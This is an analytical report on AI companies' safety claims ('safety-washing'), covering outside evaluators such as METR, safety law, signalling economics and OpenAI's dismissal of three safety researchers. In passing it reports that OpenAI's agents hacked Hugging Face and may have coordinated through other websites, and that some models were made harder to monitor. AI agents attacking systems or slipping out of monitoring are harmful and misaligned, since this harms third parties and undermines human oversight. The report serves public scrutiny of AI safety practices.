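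Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced its terms. METR has since publicly contradicted the company on a subject the company cares about, as it did in May. That is good evidence that friendship with Anthropic's staff has not silenced it. But both times METR agreed that an argument or a threshold was flawed, and did not say that Anthropic should withdraw a model. The hardest test of its independence will come if it finds a danger that would cost Anthropic billions of dollars to fix.

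METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Companies have a reason to make larger claims about its work. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A reader on LessWrong praised its investigators but accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then "taking full credit for having an independent investigation". The reader wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates American plane crashes.

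According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says outsiders conducting such an investigation should be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce their behaviour, read complete records of the incident and interview staff. They should also find out whether a particular round of training rewarded the bad behaviour. This could take weeks or months. A company that offers a few days and a selection of records may still get useful findings, but it should not call the result a full investigation. Staff must also feel free to talk in interviews, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have discouraged them.

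Evaluators need skill and comparable methods as well as access. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators need expertise in the particular system, and that results are hard to compare when everyone tests differently. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, and good software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model may miss what the whole agent can do.

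Evaluators also need someone to act on their findings. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants common standards of measurement, a way to tell the right people when a company fails, a duty to fix the problem and clarity about who is responsible. Without these, she warns, evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise".

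Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, who have government backing. It seems to recognise this difference, since it plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require the leading AI developers to accept outside evaluators. If Congress passed it, a company could no longer end outside evaluation when the findings became inconvenient.

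### When a safety claim breaks the law

Courts can order a company to hand over emails and test results that it would not otherwise publish. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices, considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions. The FTC generally doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Many state laws work similarly.

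The legal test is whether a statement misled people, because the law is meant to protect them and an honest mistake can hurt a customer as much as a lie. Requiring proof of intent would also reward executives for not asking what their engineers had found. A company that is wrong in good faith may still have to correct the claim, pay a penalty or compensate its customers.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October have so far only alleged that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. A court can judge the deception claims by asking what OpenAI told the public, what an ordinary user would have understood by it, and what OpenAI knew but left out, without deciding whether ChatGPT is safe in an engineer's sense. OpenAI's reply that no system can be perfect will help it more if customers saw that caveat before they relied on the product.

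Newspapers reported in July 2023 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI's handling of personal data and the harm that ChatGPT's false statements might do to people. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. These requests for information are not findings that any company broke the law.

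Deception law has gaps that matter for the most serious risks. It works best on specific claims to customers about a product, and badly on pledges about the future, because changing its mind later doesn't mean the company lied. A plaintiff would usually have to show that the company never meant to keep the pledge, or kept advertising it after dropping it. Anthropic announced the end of its pause commitment, which would make such a case difficult. The law also punishes misleading statements rather than danger itself, so a company that tells the public nothing about its safety work gives plaintiffs less to challenge. Fear of lawsuits could therefore make honest companies say less.

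California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses some of these gaps. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so they can't avoid the law by staying silent. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, which makes it more lenient toward honest mistakes than ordinary deception law.

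A month after the law took effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model OpenAI had rated as a high risk for cyberattacks. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model, in case it acted against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were required only for high-risk models that could also work on their own for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it.

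The allegation depends on how one reads a rule that OpenAI wrote for itself. There would have been little to argue about if the framework had made the safeguards compulsory above a set score on a named test. SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders, which would address this problem.

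Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits start in 2028, which is late for a technology that changes from month to month. An auditor with a legal duty to inspect is harder to dismiss than a reviewer the company invited. But Arthur Andersen also had a legal role when it audited Enron, so much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on what happens to a company that fails.

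### A checklist for safety claims

These questions apply to a press release as well as to a long policy document:

- What exactly did the company promise, and on what date? Save a copy, and compare it with the current version.
- What would count as breaking the promise? "We will test for dangerous abilities" is much harder to break than "we will not release a model that scores above 50% on this test".
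- Who can change or waive it, and does it still apply if competitors behave badly?
- Which danger does the evidence concern? Parental controls have nothing to do with whether an agent can escape from a test environment.
- Did anyone outside the company check? Find out what they could see, whether the company could remove their findings, and what they would lose by annoying it.
- If a scorecard gave the company a bad grade, did the graders find bad conduct or find nothing at all?
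- If someone accuses the company of breaking the law, has a court or regulator ruled, and what does the company say in reply?
- What happens to the company if it fails?

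## Whether safety-washing discredits genuine safety work

Most people will decide whether to believe an AI company by its reputation, or by the reputation of AI companies in general. False safety claims may therefore hurt people whose claims are true. The public may stop believing any company, and the word "safety" may lose its meaning. Independent researchers may appear to be on the companies' side, and staff who do real safety work may lose influence over their employers. Researchers have found some of these effects in other industries, but there is little direct evidence about AI.

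### Why a published promise is weak evidence

Suppose half of AI companies are earnest about safety and half are pretending. If 95% of the earnest companies and 80% of the pretenders publish a safety framework, a stranger who sees that a company has published one should be only slightly more confident that it is earnest:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%.

These numbers are invented, but publishing a document is easy for almost any company. Suppose 60% of earnest companies and 10% of pretenders do something harder, such as letting inspectors publish whatever they find. Seeing a company do this should raise the stranger's confidence in it from 50% to 86%.

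An honest company loses credibility when more of its competitors pretend, even if its own conduct stays the same:

| Share of companies that are earnest | Confidence after a company publishes a framework | Confidence after it does the harder thing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 54% | 86% |
| 20% | 23% | 60% |

Agreeing to a safety inspection is a costly signal because it costs a company that only pretends to care about safety more than it costs an earnest one. Suppose an inspection takes $10 million of staff time at any company. Inspectors find nothing damaging at an earnest company, but at a pretender they have a 60% chance of finding something that costs it $200 million in lost business. The pretender's average cost is then $130 million (10 + 0.6 × 200). If a reputation for safety is worth $50 million, only the earnest company will agree to the inspection. If it is worth $150 million, both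 will agree, and the public will have to judge them by what the inspectors find.

If a company can remove findings from an outside review, offering one is less risky for a company that only pretends to care about safety. The offer is therefore weaker evidence of real commitment, even if the company never abuses that right. The limits Anthropic placed on METR's reports have this drawback.

Costly signals can also be unfair to earnest companies. In the first example, the stranger should lower their confidence that a company is earnest from 50% to 31% if it doesn't do the harder thing, although 40% of earnest companies don't do it. Some of these may be too small to afford it.

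If honest companies can't convince people that their safety work is genuine, they may stop doing it. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars keep them and the cars on sale get worse. A company whose customers don't recognize its careful testing has a similar reason to test less. Its leaders' sincere fear of a disaster may still lead it to test carefully, even if customers don't reward it.

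### What happened when other industries deceived people

The Volkswagen scandal is one of the best real-world tests of whether greenwashing hurts other companies. Volkswagen had advertised its diesel cars as clean, but in September 2015 American regulators revealed that it had fitted them with software that reduced pollution during official tests but not on the road. The economists Bachmann, Ehrlich, Fan and Ruzic found in *Firms and Collective Reputation* that the scandal also reduced American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart cars. These brands gained some buyers from Volkswagen but lost more because the scandal damaged the reputation of German carmakers.

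The other carmakers may not have been innocent. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had also cheated on emissions. It was therefore not entirely unfair of buyers to suspect Mercedes-Benz because Volkswagen had cheated.

Laboratory experiments can rule out this problem because researchers choose which advertiser deceives people. In *The Defensive Consumer* (2007), Darke and Ritchie found that people who had learned that an advertisement was deceptive became less willing to believe later advertisements, including those from other companies. They had come to think worse of advertising in general. But the experiments used advertisements for ordinary products and measured reactions soon after the deception. A government official reading a technical report may not become distrustful as easily.

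Together, these studies suggest that a major safety-washing scandal would probably hurt other AI companies, especially those that look similar to the guilty one. They don't show how large the effect would be or how long it would last.

### What polls can say about trust in AI companies

Many young Americans already distrust the leaders of AI companies. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports on a CNBC and Generation Lab survey in which more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 said they did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI. Roughly 70% distrusted Sam Altman and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

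Anthropic had the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index a month earlier, and Meta had a D+. If young people shared the graders' view of the companies, they should have trusted Amodei more than Zuckerberg. They didn't, which fits the idea that outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones. But some respondents may not have trusted Amodei because they had never heard of him. Others may have known about Anthropic's safety work and still thought it inadequate, as the graders did when they gave it a D+ for existential safety.

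Older people and people outside the United States are wary too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly three in four Americans thought technology firms were doing too little to prevent harm (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026). In Britain, YouGov found that three in five people were not fans of the AI giants (Hale, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, 2026).

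None of these figures shows that safety-washing caused the distrust. The News International attributes the public's mood to anger over data centres, fears about jobs and a $17 billion settlement by Meta. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI may distrust AI companies even if all the companies' safety claims are true.

An experiment could measure the effect directly by randomly dividing participants into four groups. The first would read that an AI company had lied about its safety tests, the second that the same company had cheated on its taxes, and the third that it had opened an office. These groups would then read a true safety claim by a different AI company and say how far they believed it. The tax group is necessary because any scandal might lower trust in the industry. The fourth group would read about the lie and the second company's claim, but would also learn that an independent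 inspector had confirmed the claim, which would show whether outside checks can restore trust.

With about 400 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. A foundation that funds AI safety work could easily afford it.

### What happens to the word "safety"

People choosing where to work or which research to fund often start with how the work is labeled. If companies and researchers label ordinary product work "safety", people who want to prevent a catastrophe will find it harder to identify the projects they care about.

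Suppose a foundation divides $10 million equally among 20 genuine safety projects, so each gets $500,000. If 20 projects that do no safety work also adopt the safety label, and the foundation cannot tell them apart, each genuine project gets $250,000. But a popular label can also attract donors. If their money doubles the foundation's budget to $20 million, each genuine project gets $500,000 again, although half the budget does nothing for safety.

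Judging by the food industry, a vague label can keep its appeal long after it stops telling buyers much. Egg and meat companies often print words such as "natural" or "humanely raised" on products from industrial farms. In an American survey by the food marketing firm C.O.nxt, claims about animal welfare and naturalness still made over half of consumers more willing to buy. A farmer who spends money on better conditions then has to compete with one who only changes the label. If the same happened in AI, honest companies would lose business because people believe their competitors' false claims, rather than because people have stopped trusting safety claims altogether.

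A label can also become weaker without anyone lying. Fair Trade began largely as a way to get small farmers in poor countries a better price. As large companies joined, they wanted more than the original suppliers could easily provide. In 2011 Fair Trade USA left the international Fairtrade system and opened its coffee label to large plantations as well as small farmers' cooperatives. Critics thought this betrayed the people the label was for, while supporters pointed out that plantation workers are poor too. The forum commenter who had compared the movement with AI safety called the example only weak evidence, and noted that working with mainstream companies also changed shoppers' behaviour much faster.

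Some governments have dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments had shifted their priorities towards national security and economic growth, which explains the new names better than annoyance at false safety claims does.

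Researchers could test whether the "AI safety" label has become less informative. They could collect proposals that funders supported under that label each year since 2018, remove the label and the applicants' names, and ask experts which danger, if any, each project would reduce. If experts could clearly identify a danger for a shrinking share of projects, that would be evidence of dilution. The researchers should also count these projects, since their number might have grown even as their share fell.

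### Researchers who look like company allies

Independent researchers often need a company's models, data or money. If the company has a reputation for safety-washing, people may assume that anyone who works with it is helping with its publicity. Critics have accused METR of this, and the attacks on AI safety groups after Jacob Coxon's resignation spread similar suspicions.

Medicine provides good evidence that a company connection can make people discount sound work. In an experiment published in 2012, Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They varied the quality of each trial and whether a drug company or the government's National Institutes of Health had paid for it. The 269 doctors who answered trusted industry-funded trials less, even when the methods were equally good. They were about half as willing to prescribe a drug tested in an industry-funded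 trial as one tested in a government-funded trial.

The doctors had reason to be suspicious, because drug companies had hidden unfavourable results in the past. But discounting good and bad trials equally wastes useful evidence. AI researchers could face the same treatment if companies repeatedly exaggerate what outside evaluations found.

One exchange with Congress suggests otherwise. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a follow-up letter to OpenAI that its answers about its cybersecurity incidents were incomplete. He noted that METR had listed "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question. He would hardly have used METR's caveats against OpenAI if he had thought METR was its mouthpiece. One politician's letter is weak evidence about how most people see evaluators, but it suggests that researchers can protect their reputation by stating clearly what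 they could not establish.

An AI version of the medical experiment would be straightforward. Participants would all read the same evaluation of a model, but they would be told either that the company had paid the evaluator, that it had given the evaluator free access, or that it had no connection with the evaluator. Also varying the quality of the evaluation would show whether readers can still recognise good work when they distrust its source.

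### The dismissals at OpenAI

Safety-washing could also weaken a company's own safety staff. Executives who value a safety team mainly for publicity may welcome its reassuring findings and resent the ones that delay a product. Colleagues may come to think the team exists mainly for show.

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which became public on 1 October 2026, brought this worry into the open. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

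OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story to the news site The Information about changes that made OpenAI's models harder to monitor, and said the story had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They believed they had stayed within their jobs and within OpenAI's norms at the time. Each also had a separate explanation:

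- Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job, and the letter says OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way.
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
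- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Later reports gave more detail about OpenAI's suspicions. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs, which they deny, and that police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. OpenAI therefore had an ordinary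 reason to worry about its secrets. Disappearing messages would help someone conceal a leak, but many people use them simply for privacy.

Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since a company may enforce a real rule most strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. To find out, an investigator would need the rules as they stood at the time, the messages, and records of what happened to staff in other departments who handled information the same way.

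If the researchers' version is true, a company that publicly welcomed outside evaluators punished an employee for how he worked with one, but even that would not prove that safety-washing caused the dismissals. OpenAI's version would show only that safety staff have to follow the same rules as everyone else.

The dismissals could discourage other employees in either case, because OpenAI did not publicly explain what the three had done. Wang warned that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outsiders "could be next". The letter says former colleagues are already afraid to speak. That is the impression of three people with a grievance, but an anonymous staff survey could check it, especially if OpenAI or its competitors had asked the same questions before October.

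Other evidence about the standing of safety staff at OpenAI is more direct, though secondhand. Constantin describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats, citing The New York Times, wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, executives answered that slower testing would delay the release. If this is accurate, the employees were right about an important danger, and executives overruled them to keep the release on schedule.

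In a similar dispute in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner said OpenAI's official reason for dismissing him was that he had leaked information in a memo he shared with outside researchers. By his account in *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, the company told him it would have given him only a warning if he hadn't also written a memo about security. This too is only his side, but two similar disputes make it harder to blame everything on one confusing investigation.

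The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. A promise that broad might protect someone who gave away a model's design and called it a safety concern. Korbak and colleagues made the narrower request that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would protect honest staff and make it easier for OpenAI to prove a real violation.

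### How an insincere promise can help

Some scholars think hypocrisy can be useful. In *CSR as aspirational talk* (2013), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argued that a company that describes itself as better than it is may later improve, because its words raise the expectations of staff and the public. On this view, demanding that companies promise only what they already do would remove a source of pressure to improve.

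One example from international politics is the Helsinki Accords, which the Soviet Union signed in 1975 largely because they recognised Europe's postwar borders. By signing, it also promised to respect human rights, apparently without much intention of doing so. The next year, dissidents in Moscow formed a group to monitor whether it kept that promise, and others across Eastern Europe cited the accords against their governments. The promise gave them an argument but did not protect them, and many went to prison.

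Politicians already use AI companies' promises in this way. OpenAI's code of conduct for its suppliers forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, and a 2024 letter released by Senator Schatz's office asked whether OpenAI followed the same practices itself. A September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) questioned OpenAI about the Safety and Security Committee it had created. The three dismissed researchers likewise urged OpenAI to honour Sam Altman's public commitment of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

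These examples show that promises give critics something specific to ask about, but not that the companies behaved better as a result. A promise is more likely to help when outsiders can see whether the company has kept it and the law can punish a breach, as California's SB 53 can for published frameworks.

Insincere safety promises make an honest company's promises less believable, but they may also force a dishonest company to act better later. If critics tell everyone to ignore safety promises, they give up that pressure on dishonest companies without making honest companies more believable.

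### The cost of false accusations

Wrongly accusing a company of safety-washing can discourage real safety work. Suppose a genuine safety programme costs $20 million and a fake one costs $2 million. Either earns the company trust worth $50 million, unless critics discredit it, in which case it earns nothing.

If critics denounce 10% of genuine programmes and 80% of fake ones, a genuine programme makes an average profit of $25 million (0.9 × 50 − 20), compared with $8 million for a fake one (0.2 × 50 − 2). If critics become so suspicious that they denounce 70% of genuine programmes, but still only 80% of fake ones, the genuine programme loses $5 million on average while the fake one still makes $8 million. A company that cares only about money should then choose the fake programme.

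Companies may also keep quiet about their climate targets, a practice called "greenhushing". In 2022 South Pole, a consultancy that sells climate services, surveyed more than 1,200 companies with climate plans and found that about a quarter of those with science-based targets did not intend to publicise them. Fear of accusations is a plausible reason, but these companies may also have doubted they would meet the targets.

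Silence would be a bigger problem in AI, because outsiders depend heavily on what companies disclose. Senator Blumenthal noted in a letter that OpenAI had acknowledged its Astra model would be harder to monitor, and asked why the company had deployed it anyway. The question was fair, and the public needed an answer. But a rival that had made its own model harder to monitor without admitting it would have avoided the question. Critics can reduce this problem by crediting a company for the disclosure while condemning the decision, and by pressing its rivals to disclose the same facts.

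An accusation is also less likely to hurt honest work if it names a particular claim and gives the evidence against it. Saying "OpenAI exaggerated this test result" doesn't condemn the rest of the company's safety research, or people who have never worked for an AI company, the way "AI safety is marketing" does.

### What environmental reporting can teach

Shared measures would let an honest company show that it is better than its rivals. Environmental reporting has long produced both useful and confusing measures.

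After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US Congress required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released every year. Anyone could look up the figures. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the government first published the figures in 1989. Reported releases fell by nearly half over the next decade.

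Other laws caused some of that fall, and some may not have been real, since factories estimated many of their own figures and could change their methods. Still, the reports covered the same chemicals in the same units at every factory, so a company could not choose a flattering measure.

General ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct have worked less well. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six rating agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their scores. The agencies disagreed mostly because they measured the same things differently, and much less because they gave subjects different weights. For AI scorecards, this suggests that agreeing on how to count an incident or define an outside test may be more useful than arguing over their weight in the final grade.

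AI safety has no unit of measurement comparable to tonnes of mercury, but some useful facts can be counted. Regulators could require every large developer to report how many of its models outsiders tested before release, what share of its training runs it monitored, and how many days passed between discovering an incident and telling the people affected. A common reporting rule would have made public the date OpenAI learned that its agents might have used other websites for coordination. Without one, Senator Blumenthal had to ask the company when it learned this and why it had not disclosed it.

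Incident counts can also mislead, because a company that searches hard for incidents will find more of them than one that doesn't look. A simple ranking by count would therefore make the careful company look worse. In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the Hugging Face attack, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. But a monitor that raised an alarm every hour would also have caught it, so readers need the number of false alarms during normal work too, reported in the same form by every company.

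The commenter who had studied Fair Trade recommended limiting the number of competing certificates and warned that flexible standards are especially easy to weaken. Companies will have to help write standards for AI because they know most about their systems, but they should not be able to choose whichever certificate is easiest to get.
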